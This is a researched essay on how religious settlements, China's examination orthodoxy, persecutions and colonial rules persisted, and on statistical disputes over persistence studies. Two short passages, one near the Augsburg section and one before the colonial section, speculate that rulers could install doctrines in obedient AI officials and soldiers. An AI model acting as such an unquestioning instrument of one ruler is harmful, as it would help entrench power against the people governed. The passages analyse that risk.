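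Rulers made the choice, and the peace did not grant toleration to individuals (introductory note to the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*). *The Protestant Ethic and Work* (Spenkuch 2010) cites historians' estimates that only about 10 per cent of the population ever showed a lasting interest in the Reformation's ideas, but that as many as 80 per cent were Protestant by the end of the century. Most of them must have changed church because their ruler did. Few could have moved away instead, since most were serfs who could not afford to buy their freedom.

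The Peace of Augsburg was a compromise, and Kohnle, in *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, traces many later conflicts to its omissions and ambiguities. Catholics treated 1552 as the date when Protestants had to stop taking church property. Protestants thought the clause setting that date justified taking more, according to Duhamelle's (2010) review of Ralf-Peter Fuchs's *Ein „Medium zum Frieden“*, a book on the Westphalian settlement.

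The two sides had never agreed on the rule about bishops' lands either. King Ferdinand, who negotiated the peace for his brother, Emperor Charles V, decreed it. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant so that he could marry, and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, so if he had succeeded, Protestants would have had a majority of four to three. Catholic forces drove him out in the war that followed.

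Several princes adopted Calvinism even though the Peace of Augsburg did not cover it. A territory could change religion whenever it got a new ruler. Calvinist princes often sent their sons to Jesuit schools because the teaching was better, and many of those sons later restored Catholicism.

In 1629, during the Thirty Years War, the emperor imposed the Catholic reading of the 1552 date and ordered Protestants to return what they had taken since. The King of Sweden gave this order as one of his reasons for invading.

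### The 1624 rule

The Peace of Westphalia confirmed the Peace of Augsburg but changed its rules. Whichever side had held a church property on 1 January 1624 would keep it, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images. Subjects whose faith differed from their ruler's could continue to worship publicly or privately if they had done so at any time in 1624. Those who had not could still pray at home, attend services in a neighbouring territory, and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. Rulers could not exclude them from guilds, hospitals or churchyards. Calvinists gained the same rights as Lutherans and Catholics, but groups such as the Anabaptists remained unprotected.

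A ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert with him. Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, notes exceptions for the Habsburgs, who kept this power in most of their own lands, and for the Rhine Palatinate, which returned to its 1618 position. Rulers could also still, with three years' notice, expel subjects whose faith was not protected by its status in 1624. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants, most with far less notice.

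Nobody knows exactly why the negotiators settled on 1624. Each side first proposed the date that suited it best. Duhamelle suggests that the sides may have agreed on 1624 because nobody had proposed it at the start, so nobody knew in detail what they stood to gain from it.

Officials often struggled to establish the religious situation in 1624 because the local people they questioned gave contradictory answers. By 1651 the two sides had listed 119 disputed cases, of which they considered only 31 resolved. The parishes of Osnabrück ended up with the religion they had in 1650, and the duchies of Jülich and Cleves used 1651 as their reference year. Only a minority of places applied the 1624 rule exactly. The rule's main achievement was therefore to discourage further changes, and many other dates might have worked equally well.

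### Why a fixed date was more stable

Under the Augsburg rule, every succession put a territory's religion in doubt. Suppose each of a thousand territories got a new ruler every twenty years on average, and one new ruler in ten changed the official religion. About five would then change sides each year. Each change could transfer church lands and shift votes in the empire's assembly, so both sides had reason to pressure heirs and intervene in disputed successions.

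Under the 1624 rule, a prince's conversion no longer changed the religion of his territory. When the Elector of Saxony became Catholic in 1697 to gain the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Schmidt argues that the settlement removed the basis for the policy of religious expansion that had caused so much tension around 1600.

The treaties differed in more than the date. By 1648 both sides were exhausted, and Sweden and France had become guarantors of the peace. The assembly could no longer decide religious questions by majority vote, so the larger Catholic side could not outvote the Protestants. Despite its many flaws, the Peace of Augsburg had prevented a general war for more than sixty years.

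*Amnestie und Normaljahre* (2021), a study of how peacemakers used reference years to settle rights to property and worship, covers the French Edict of Nantes of 1598 as well as the Westphalian settlement. The edict allowed Protestants to worship where they had done so in 1596 and 1597. But it was a royal decree, and Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. The German reference year lasted until Napoleon's wars broke up the empire, probably because no single ruler had the power to change it.

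An AI system that obeyed whoever held office would be more like the Augsburg rule, while one that applied rules no single principal could change would be more like the 1624 rule.

### How much of the old map remains

Spenkuch classified Germany's 437 counties by their official religion around 1624 and compared them with the religion of 11,364 adults surveyed in the early 2000s. In historically Protestant counties, 40 per cent called themselves Protestant, compared with 23 per cent in historically Catholic ones. This gap of 17 percentage points rises to 27 after adjusting for whether people grew up in East Germany, which was historically Protestant but where most people have no religion. The gap is 21 points when comparing only counties in the same federal state.

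These gaps estimate counterfactual persistence if the princes' choices were unrelated to other local influences on religion. That assumption is partly plausible, since many princes followed their consciences or their alliances, but Protestantism also spread more easily near Luther's Wittenberg and far from the emperor's seats of power.

Ortiz-Covarrubias finds a larger gap in West German municipalities. In 2022, 57 per cent of people in historically Catholic areas were Catholic, compared with 16 per cent in historically Protestant ones. If the gap was close to 100 points in 1624 and shrank at a constant percentage rate, its half-life has been about 310 years. The gap in 1624 was probably somewhat smaller, since subjects rarely all shared their ruler's faith.

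Some of this decline comes from people leaving both churches rather than from the two faiths mixing. Among members of the two main churches, Catholics make up about 80 per cent in historically Catholic areas and 26 per cent in historically Protestant ones.

At the historical border itself, the Catholic share rises by only 3.3 points, much less than these averages suggest. People may have moved or married across such short distances, and the reconstructed border may be slightly wrong in places. Around the former Prince-Bishopric of Münster, where the data are more detailed, the estimated jump ranges from 23 to 59 points, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

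### Families, parishes, schools and parties

In 1803 Germany's rulers merged the empire's territories into a few dozen larger states, most of which had both Catholic and Protestant subjects. Most villages kept their religion, although few governments still had a reason to enforce it.

Families account for much of this persistence. In Spenkuch's survey, 92 per cent of West German Catholics had a Catholic mother, and 89 per cent of Protestants had a Protestant mother. His figures imply that about 79 per cent of West Germans with Catholic mothers were Catholic, and about 72 per cent of those with Protestant mothers were Protestant. Most of the others had left religion altogether.

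Those rates are too low to have preserved the religious map for four centuries. If 79 per cent of each generation had kept their mothers' faith and no converts had replaced the rest, about 5 per cent would still hold it after thirteen generations. Earlier families must have passed on their religion far more reliably.

Marriage within each church helped preserve the religious divide, because parents who shared a faith had only one to pass on to their children. Only about 12 per cent of the West German Catholics had a Protestant father, and the same share of Protestants had a Catholic father. Many of these people were born when the Catholic Church still required couples in mixed marriages to promise to raise their children as Catholics.

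The 1624 rule also let each parish keep its buildings and income, so a village's nearest church usually belonged to the old official faith. Several West German states, including Bavaria, ran separate Catholic and Protestant public elementary schools into the 1960s.

Religious identity also came to shape party loyalty. In the 1870s Chancellor Otto von Bismarck tried to reduce the Catholic Church's influence, and Catholics rallied behind the Centre Party, which kept a stable share of their votes for six decades. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1945 for both Catholics and Protestants, drew many of their people and ideas from the Centre Party. Ortiz-Covarrubias finds that Catholics are 16 percentage points more likely than Protestants to say their parents felt close to the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party (together known as the Union).

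### Migration and departures

By 1947 Germany had taken in more than 10 million expellees and other displaced people, and the authorities often housed them wherever there was room. The number of counties in which one faith had more than 90 per cent of the population fell from 247 in 1939 to 82 in 1946. Germany's loss of its eastern territories may explain part of that fall. The newcomers made the local majorities smaller, but in most western regions the majority faith stayed the same.

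East Germany changed much more. Its communist government pressed teenagers to take part in a secular coming-of-age ceremony instead of confirmation, and often kept active Christians out of universities and good jobs. In Spenkuch's sample, 77 per cent of people who grew up there had no religion, compared with 21 per cent in the West. Four decades of hostile government apparently weakened religious identity more than the previous three centuries of changing rulers had. Ortiz-Covarrubias leaves the East out of his analysis, so his figures cover only the part of Germany where the old religious boundaries survived best.

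People in the West are now leaving the churches without any such pressure. In the 2022 census, a little over half of Germany's population belonged to neither of the main churches. By the churches' counts, the Catholic Church had about 19.8 million members at the end of 2024 and the Protestant churches about 18 million. That year roughly 320,000 people left the Catholic Church and 345,000 left the Protestant churches, or about 1.6 and 1.9 per cent of their members. At those rates, departures alone would halve both memberships in around forty years.

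### Belief, identity and behaviour

Religious identity has lasted better than the doctrines that once divided Germans. The peace of 1555 excluded Calvinists because their doctrine differed from that of the Lutherans, but the two groups' churches have shared clergy and sacraments since 1948. Only the geographic divide between Catholics and Protestants is still clearly visible.

Catholics and Protestants still differ somewhat on moral issues. Ortiz-Covarrubias compared their answers to 51 survey questions and found the clearest differences on these issues, including abortion. Catholics were 8 points less likely than Protestants to consider abortion morally acceptable and 7 points more likely to want it banned.

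Between 2009 and 2025, Catholics were also about 11 percentage points more likely than Protestants to vote for the Union, even among people who described themselves as equally religious. This suggests that identity matters apart from devotion. The geographical gap is shrinking, however. In 1990 the Union won 58 per cent of the vote in historically Catholic municipalities and 43 per cent in Protestant ones; by 2025 it won 39 and 31 per cent. At the old border the difference is only one or two points, or three to five excluding places within a kilometre of it.

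The evidence on work is weaker. Spenkuch tested Max Weber's theory that Protestantism encouraged hard work, and found that people in historically Protestant counties worked about one hour more per week than those in historically Catholic counties and were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to be self-employed. If religion caused the whole difference, being Protestant would add about three hours a week. He treats that estimate as an upper limit, because Catholics with hard-working Protestant neighbours may work longer too.

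These results are somewhat fragile. The effect on hours is no longer statistically significant when he compares only counties within the same state, and the effect on self-employment nearly disappears without the survey's weights, which correct for uneven sampling. Protestants may also be more likely to have a degree, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. He found no clear effect on earnings, and Ortiz-Covarrubias found no difference in average income or inequality at the old border.

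## State-enforced orthodoxy and the Chinese examination system

German princes set their subjects' religion by law, and later generations learned it mainly from their families. Chinese emperors instead promoted a doctrine by controlling who could rise in government. For most of the period from 1313 to 1905, a man who wanted a government career had to master Confucian texts as the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) had interpreted them. Three dynasties used this standard, and foreign conquerors founded two of them.

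### How Zhu Xi's readings became the standard

The examinations began on a small scale around the end of the sixth century, and the Tang dynasty opened them to most men in 622. Wang and Yang, in *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*, write that the system emerged gradually and that people at the time did not foresee its consequences. The Song dynasty (960–1279) made the examinations the main route to office as part of a wider effort to strengthen the court against generals and local powerholders, according to Inference's *The Chinese Civil Examinations*.

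The Song court also had clerks copy the papers so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting. It stopped local officials from recommending candidates as well. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* compares prefectures with and without prominent families, who were best placed to abuse the old rules. The reforms raised the share of commoners among successful candidates and reduced unrest in the prefectures where such families lived.

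Zhu Xi grouped four short Confucian works as the Four Books and wrote commentaries on them. The Song court banned his school as "false learning" in the 1190s, and he died while the ban was in force. But in 1313, according to the Pluralism Project's *Four Books*, the Mongol Yuan dynasty made the Four Books the basis of the examinations, with Zhu's commentaries as the approved interpretation.

This decision had little effect at first. The Mongols awarded only about 1,100 of the highest degrees, and Elman (2014), in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*, describes the orthodoxy of that time as more nominal than real. The Ming dynasty replaced them in 1368 and followed the Yuan precedent, though it could have returned to the Song practice of balancing poetry against essays on the classics. In *晚期中華帝國的科舉與選士*, the Chinese translation of one of his books, Elman dates the large-scale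 reproduction of Zhu's doctrine to 1384, when the Ming began to spread it through nationwide examinations. The Ming awarded more than 25,000 of the highest degrees.

A minor decision by the Mongol dynasty, which held few examinations, may therefore have determined what millions of boys memorised for the next five centuries. But the decision may have mattered less than this, since Zhu Xi's school already had many followers among scholars and might have become the orthodoxy without the Mongols' help.

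### Levels, odds and the eight-part essay

Candidates had to pass three levels in order. The structure below comes from Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, and the pass rates from HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect*:

| Level | Pass rate | What a pass brought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefecture | 1 to 1.5% | Exemption from taxes and corporal punishment |
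| Province | 6% | Eligibility for lower offices |
| National (*jinshi* degree) | 17.7% | Usually a middle or high office |

Roughly one candidate in 6,000 would pass all three examinations at the first attempt. But men could try as often as they liked, at any age, and some families sent a grandfather, father and son into the hall together. If luck alone decided each attempt, with a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, someone who sat the lowest examination ten times would have about a 14 per cent chance of passing it.

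The main test was the "eight-legged" essay. A candidate received a short quotation from the Four Books and had to explain it in a fixed series of sections, including four pairs of passages matched in length and grammar. The form let examiners reject weak papers quickly. Even so, Elman writes that they had too many essays to read each one carefully and that the final rankings were haphazard. He warns against treating their marking as a consistent attempt to impose orthodoxy. The syllabus probably influenced candidates more through their years of preparation than through the marking.

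### From syllabus to family investment and back

The system reproduced itself in four steps:

1. The court offered office and status to men who mastered the syllabus.
2. Families paid for their sons to learn it.
3. A few sons passed and became officials, some of whom set and marked later examinations. Most failed, and many of them made a living by teaching the same texts.
4. Both groups had invested years in the syllabus and would lose by its removal, so they had reason to defend it, and the next generation of parents had reason to expect that it would last.

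A boy had to memorise the Four Books and one of the Five Classics, an older set of texts, usually by the time he was 16 to 21. Bai and Jia cite an estimate, based on a single region, that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate, and that 30 to 40 per cent of households had that much. Clans pooled money to educate promising boys from poorer branches. The Ming let merchants' sons compete for the first time, which led merchant families to put their wealth into classical education. According to Elman, peasants and artisans seldom got far, although many could hope that a grandson would.

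Passing the examinations also tied graduates to their examiners. Bai and Jia (2026), in *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged*, followed 24,269 men who took part in the national examinations under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). Men who did well or had ties to powerful examiners were more likely to reach high office, and each advantage increased the value of the other. Because the well-connected officials who rose had usually also done well in the examinations, the system could look fair even though connections mattered a great deal.

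The examination system also constrained emperors. Its graduates tutored them, and scholars regarded a ruling family as illegitimate if it abandoned the classical ideals they had defined.

But the loop passed on knowledge of the doctrine much better than belief in it. The examinations included no poetry from 1370 to 1756, but educated men kept writing it. Wang Yangming (1472–1528), who had passed the national examination, attracted a large following with a philosophy that rejected central parts of Zhu Xi's.

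### New dynasties and new readings

When the Manchus conquered China in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty, they began holding Ming-style examinations almost at once. Elman attributes this to their fear of losing power quickly, as the Mongols had. A conqueror needed about 20,000 officials to govern the empire, and the old syllabus had already trained far more men than that. Even the Taiping rebels, who nearly overthrew the Qing in the 1850s, held their own examinations, based on Christian texts instead of Confucian ones.

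Regional quotas for the lowest examination barely changed either. The 1724 quotas stayed in force until 1851, and a revised set lasted from 1873 until the examinations were abolished, although the population of each prefecture changed.

The syllabus changed more. In the eighteenth century, scholars who studied the history of words and manuscripts began to challenge the approved readings. Yan Ruoqu, for instance, had shown that some chapters of the *Book of Documents*, one of the Five Classics, were much later forgeries. Zhu's school had based much of its account of the moral mind on a passage in one of these chapters. The chapters stayed in the syllabus, but examiners who accepted the new scholarship started to set questions about it. The court also brought back poetry in 1756 and required all Five Classics from 1787, partly to make the examinations harder as the number of candidates grew.

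In *Examination Systems, China*, Elman argues that this periodic questioning by insiders gave the system credibility with outsiders. If he is right, the examinations lasted by incorporating changes, as Norway's constitution has. The standard of 1313 was still in place in 1900, but it no longer determined how the best scholars interpreted the classics.

### Abolition and revolution

Repeated military defeats turned many officials against the examinations, which tested neither science nor engineering. The court relaxed the essay format in 1901 and agreed in January 1904 to phase the system out over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers credited the victory to Japanese schools. On 2 September 1905, the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished every level of the examinations at once.

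According to the edict, abolition could not wait because students would keep hoping for a degree as long as the examinations existed, and nobody would put enough effort into modern schools. The reformers understood the loop and decided to break it at the first step, by withdrawing the reward. Many of them had benefited from it themselves. Zhang Zhidong, one of the officials who petitioned for abolition, had come third in the national examination of 1863. People who have invested in a doctrine usually defend it, but they may stop if they think it will get their country conquered.

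Bai and Jia (2015) tested whether abolishing the exams helped bring down the dynasty. Fixed quotas had given men in some of China's 262 prefectures a much better chance of a degree than men in others. If lost prospects drove people to revolt, revolutionary activity should have risen most where quotas per head were highest. They traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of the main revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906, and compared high-quota and low-quota prefectures before and after abolition.

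After September 1905, a prefecture one standard deviation above the average in (logged) quotas per head became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary, which is about half the average probability. Before then, high-quota and low-quota prefectures had shown no difference in trend. High-quota prefectures were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, against an average of roughly 15 percent. Quotas did not predict where the anti-foreign Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out, so these prefectures don't seem to have been more rebellious in general.

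This is good evidence that abolition turned some would-be officials into revolutionaries, but weaker evidence about how much it contributed to the fall of the Qing. A comparison between prefectures can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, and the membership lists end in 1906, little more than a year after the edict. Hatred of Manchu rule and anger at defeats by foreign powers would have produced a revolutionary movement even without abolition.

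Established families coped better. Many sent their sons to study abroad, and the government gave returning students titles modelled on the old degrees. Bai and Jia therefore think the main losers were men who had hoped to join the elite, not those already in it.

### Examination success and schooling today

In *Long live keju!*, Chen, Kung and Ma compare the number of *jinshi* per capita that each of 278 prefectures produced under the Ming and Qing with schooling there in 2010. They estimate that doubling *jinshi* density leads to 8.5 per cent more years of schooling. In a prefecture where people average eight years, that would be about eight extra months.

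Rich places may have produced both more *jinshi* and more schools, so the researchers needed something that affected examination success but had no other link to schooling today. They used each prefecture's distance by river from the nearest pine and bamboo forests, which supplied the materials for ink and paper, because books were cheaper in places closer to them. The method is ingenious but not conclusive, since rivers also carry other goods, and trade could have made these places richer for reasons unrelated to the examinations.

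The study also found likely channels for this persistence. Survey respondents whose ancestors came from high-*jinshi* prefectures spent more time helping their children with homework, and those prefectures built more schools in the twentieth century. The prefectures' advantage in producing high-ranking officials disappeared after the Communists took power in 1949.

The effects on business are much less clear. *Understanding the long‐term effects of Keju* (Li and Wang, 2022) finds less entrepreneurship today in places that once had many *jinshi*, while the economist Xiangyu Shi finds that the examinations increased business creation.

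The emperors encouraged respect for education only as a means of teaching their doctrine. That respect has persisted, but few families today make their children memorise Zhu Xi's writings.

### The Cathars and Japan's hidden Christians

Other rulers enforced doctrine mainly by punishing dissent. The Cathars of southern France believed that an evil power had made the material world, and they rejected the Catholic sacraments. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209. From the 1230s inquisitors questioned whole villages and kept written records, which let them catch people in contradictions years later. In 1245 and 1246 two inquisitors in Toulouse interrogated more than 5,000 people. The last known Cathar holy man in the region died at the stake in 1321.

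Persecution of the Cathars worked partly because their faith depended on so few people. Believers thought they needed a rite to be saved, and only the "perfect", a small group who lived under strict vows, could perform it. Once inquisitors had killed or driven out the perfect, nobody could create new ones. Some historians doubt that the Cathars ever had an organised church and think inquisitors imposed the idea on scattered local beliefs, which would mean the inquisitors had less to destroy than they supposed.

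Japan's Tokugawa government banned Christianity nationwide in 1614, when the country had perhaps 300,000 Christians. It executed or expelled the missionaries, paid informers, and made every household register with a Buddhist temple. Officials around Nagasaki made people step on Christian images to prove they were not believers. By the mid-1640s, no priests were still free.

Catholic teaching allows a layperson to baptise when no priest is available. Villagers near Nagasaki chose their own baptisers and keepers of the church calendar, and taught their children prayers in a mixture of Japanese, Portuguese and Latin that they gradually stopped understanding. In 1865 some of them revealed themselves to a French priest who had just opened a church for foreigners. The Japanese government exiled more than 3,000 villagers before it stopped enforcing its ban on Christianity in 1873. Perhaps 30,000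 hidden Christians had survived. Many rejoined the Catholic Church, while others kept their own version because they thought it was the true one.

Local officials had helped Japan's hidden Christians, whether out of mercy or self-interest. In 1805 investigators on the Amakusa islands found about 5,000 people practising a suspicious religion. Executing so many farmers would have ruined the local economy, so the authorities classed them as followers of an improper custom instead of Christianity and let them go after they renounced the custom.

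### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition, which lasted from 1478 to 1834, had a small professional staff. Sixteen tribunals, each headed by three inquisitors, covered what is now Spain. They relied on secret denunciations by neighbours and on unpaid local assistants, many of whom served only for the prestige. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) compiles records of 67,521 trials and estimates a total of about 136,000, or some 380 a year. Few people ever faced trial, so the Inquisition worked mainly through fear, which it spread with public sentencing ceremonies.

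The researchers measured persecution in each municipality by the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. They then compared places with similar geography and population. Where persecution had been more frequent, people today attend church more often, trust others less and have lower incomes, estimated from the brightness of lights at night. The average share of residents with a high-school education is 47.5 per cent, and it would be about 2.7 percentage points lower in a municipality with a trial in half of all years than in one with no trials. They calculate that Spain's national income would be 4.1 per cent higher if the Inquisition had never existed.

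The evidence suggests that inquisitors targeted richer places rather than ones that were already poor. The Inquisition financed itself through fines and confiscations, and persecution was about five times as intense in Castilian towns that had an early hospital, a sign of local wealth. Even so, controlling for hospitals reduces the estimated effect of persecution on income by about a third. More than half of municipalities have no recorded trials, and the researchers often can't tell whether none took place or the records are lost. They accept that they haven't strictly proved causation. Neighbouring towns also resemble each other, which can make such results look more certain than they are.

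China may offer a parallel. The Qing punished writers whose work officials judged seditious, and *‘Forgetting’ or ‘Precipitation’* reports slightly lower social trust today in places linked to these cases. In both countries the damage to trust, if it is real, outlived the institutions that caused it, although neither the inquisitors nor the emperors intended to create centuries of distrust between neighbours.

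### When rewards outlast repression

An orthodoxy maintained by rewards is more likely to survive a change of ruler than one maintained by punishment. A new ruler needs administrators and can use those trained on the old syllabus, even if he cares nothing for the syllabus. He has no similar use for people who hunt down opponents of a doctrine he doesn't share. The Manchus kept the Ming examinations, while Japan's new government stopped enforcing the ban on Christianity within six years of overthrowing the Tokugawa, largely because Western governments objected.

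This advantage depends on the reward having no close rival, and Elman notes that no other career in imperial China offered comparable status. Once the state withdrew the reward, Zhu Xi's commentaries lost most of their readers within a generation. Japan's hidden Christians, by contrast, kept their faith for two and a half centuries when it could only bring them harm. Rewarding people for learning a doctrine can preserve it while the rewards last, but people who hold a belief despite suffering for it may be harder to dissuade.

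Both methods need staff who do roughly what the ruler intends. Examinations require candidates to trust that the markers are fair, which is why the emperor executed 56 officials in 1781 for selling degrees in Gansu province. Persecution requires people to denounce their neighbours and officials to act on what they hear. The Spanish tribunals kept their powers into the nineteenth century, but they held far fewer trials and often acquitted the accused as liberal ideas spread in the late eighteenth century.

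AI could remove the need to win over such people. If designers can choose AI systems' goals, as MacAskill expects in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a ruler could install a doctrine in AI officials instead of spending twenty years teaching it to boys who might privately disagree. He would also have no reason to offer careers to the ambitious. China's experience after 1905 suggests that closing off those careers creates enemies, but a ruler with machine soldiers might not need to fear them.

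## Colonial institutions and the dispute over their legacy

The Manchus kept the Ming examinations because they needed trained officials, and governments that took over former colonies often had similar reasons to keep colonial rules. European powers had set rules for who owned land, who had to work for whom and who paid which taxes. These rules gave some local people an income, and those people often took charge after independence.

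Such rules can survive even if they make a country poorer. Suppose a state monopoly on buying crops earns a hundred well-connected families 100 units a year and costs a million farmers 200 units. If the monopoly ended, each family would lose 1 unit a year while each farmer would gain only 0.0002, so the families have much more reason to organise than the farmers do. If the new rulers come from those families, nobody in power has a reason to abolish the monopoly.

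If this is right, places that had different colonial rules should still differ today. Economists have reported many such differences, but there is now a serious dispute about how many are real.

### Settler mortality and property rights

The most famous study is by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Where few European settlers died of disease, many came, and they set up institutions that protected property and limited the government.
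2. Where many died, Europeans mostly stayed away and set up "extractive" states, whose main purpose was to transfer the colony's resources to the colonial power.
3. Both kinds of institution persisted after independence.
4. Countries with secure property rights became richer.

Rich countries can afford better courts, so a correlation between property rights and income would not show which caused which. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the death rates of soldiers, bishops and sailors in the colonies as an instrument, a variable that affected institutions but had no other link to income today. They estimated that differences in institutions explain about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies. Once they took institutions into account, African countries and countries near the equator were no poorer than others.

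The assumption that there are no other links is debatable. The diseases that killed settlers may still make people poorer, and settlers brought schooling and trading connections as well as laws.

David Albouy, in *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*, disputed the death rates themselves. He found that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample were assigned rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also combined rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, with many of the soldiers on campaign, in a way that favoured the hypothesis. When he adjusted for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer robust.

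In their reply, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected that Albouy had dropped all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60 per cent of the data. Losing that many countries would make even a real relationship hard to detect. But countries assigned a neighbour's death rate add little new information, so the original sample of 64 countries contained fewer than 64 independent observations.

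### Forced labour, slave trades and landlords

Other researchers have looked for differences within a single country, where fewer other factors vary. From 1573 to 1812, Spain made communities in part of the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell compared households on either side of the boundary of this labour draft in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). She found that household consumption today is about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth about 6 percentage points higher.

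Districts inside the draft area still have worse roads and more subsistence farmers than those outside it. Dell attributes this partly to their never having had a powerful local elite, which doesn't fit the usual story about such elites. Spain kept large landowners out of the draft area because they would have competed for workers. Outside it, landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built.

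In India, landlords appear to have done harm. British officials gave land rights to landlords in some districts and to cultivators in others. Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, found that wheat yields after independence were 23 per cent higher in the districts without landlords, and infant mortality 40 per cent lower. India abolished the landlord system in the early 1950s, but most of the gap in yields opened in the mid-1960s, when new seeds and public investment arrived and the former landlord districts made less use of them.

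Africa's slave trades began before most colonial rule. Nathan Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimated how many people slave traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900, and found that countries that lost more people are poorer today. *Persistence* (Sevilla, 2023) re-analyzed the data and put the size of the correlation at 0.49, meaning that a country one standard deviation higher in slave exports had an income about half a standard deviation lower.

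Sevilla thinks this figure is probably too high. With so few countries, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. If the true effect is about as big as similar research suggests, significant estimates from a sample of this size would exaggerate it about threefold on average. He also found that the effect in Nunn's instrumental-variable analysis, which uses distance as the instrument, disappears after controlling for each place's prosperity before colonisation.

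### Why unrelated maps often match

All of these studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Rich countries are mostly near other rich countries, and villages in the same valley share a climate, a market and often a religion. When two unrelated variables both cluster geographically like this, they will often correlate by chance.

Researchers usually judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. If there is no real effect, chance should produce a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that each observation provides new information.

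In a hypothetical country with ten provinces of ten villages each, where all the villages in a province are alike, two unrelated traits will have a correlation of at least 0.33, positive or negative, about a third of the time. A researcher who treats the villages as a hundred separate observations would calculate a t-statistic of about 3.5 for a correlation of 0.33, which looks overwhelming. Using the ten provinces as the observations gives a t-statistic of about 1.

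Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated a more realistic version. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and generated two random patterns with realistic clustering, which they called "Historical Variable" and "Modern Outcome". Although the patterns were unrelated, the t-statistic was above 2 in 38 per cent of the simulations, above 3 in 21 per cent and above 4 in 8 per cent. A researcher would have needed a t-statistic of 4.4 to have the confidence that 2 normally gives.

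The clustering was so strong that the 250 towns gave only about as much information for estimating an average as twelve independent towns would. The simulation also left out broad trends, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and including them would have made the problem worse.

In an earlier article, *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) compared these random patterns to clouds in which people see faces. Kelly found that random patterns outperformed some historical variables more than a third of the time, even though those variables seemed to have only a one-in-a-million chance of being flukes.

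### Thirty studies re-examined

Conley and Kelly then re-ran one leading regression from each of 30 studies in prominent journals. Their procedure had three parts:

1. They controlled for broad geographical patterns by fitting a smooth surface over the map.
2. They grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four, and calculated the uncertainty from those regions instead of from individual towns or districts.
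3. Where they could, they replaced the historical variable with random patterns that were just as clustered, to check that the method found a significant "effect" only about 5 per cent of the time.

The original studies' methods did badly on the last check. In 21 of the 24 studies where Conley and Kelly could run it, more than 10 per cent of the random patterns came out as statistically significant.

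The table gives p-values for some of the studies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Cause and outcome | Original method | With simple geographical controls | Full procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settler mortality and property rights | Below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Peru's labour draft and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
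| Slave exports and national income | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| The Spanish Inquisition and local income | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Of the 30 studies, only two remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. Drelichman and colleagues' study of the Spanish Inquisition is one of the two significant at 5 per cent, but it fails a more conservative test that estimates the effect separately in each region. The slave-trade result has a p-value of 0.09 under a less conservative method that Conley and Kelly consider adequate for that study. Conley and Kelly did not re-run Banerjee and Iyer's work on landlords.

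These numbers are close to what chance alone would produce. If none of the 30 effects were real, one or two would still appear significant at 5 per cent on average, and about three at 10 per cent. But Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant effect may still be real, and write of history's legacies that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They tested only one regression per paper, and say they aren't trying to disprove any individual study.

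Their procedure does make real effects hard to detect. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to count as significant. If a true effect is twice its properly calculated standard error, an ordinary test would detect it about half the time, and a test with four regions less than 30 per cent of the time. But if all 30 studies had effects that size, eight or nine should have passed, and only two did. So most of the effects are probably smaller than that relative to their standard errors, and some may be zero.

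The main defence of the field comes from Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote both the Inquisition study and the pogrom study. His survey *Persistence* (2020) appeared after Kelly's earlier criticism but before Conley and Kelly's paper. Voth accepts that researchers often misattribute causes and search for significant results, but he still concludes that persistence is real. For example, countries' incomes in 1500 explain about 20 per cent of the variation in their incomes in 1998, even though standard growth models predict that poor countries should catch up within decades.

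This is a reasonable argument that something persists, but it can't show which historical event was responsible. Voth is sceptical of some of the boldest claims. He doubts a study that links national incomes today to technology in 1000 BC, because technology then is a poor guide to conditions in the year 0 or 1500. The study's p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.83 when Conley and Kelly add simple geographical controls.

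### Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote

The German case shows the same problems as the colonial cases over an even longer period, and it has prompted the longest argument over any of these studies. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1348, many people blamed Jews, and mobs and town authorities killed Jewish communities in much of Germany but spared others. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, found that towns that had pogroms then were more antisemitic than other towns almost 600 years later.

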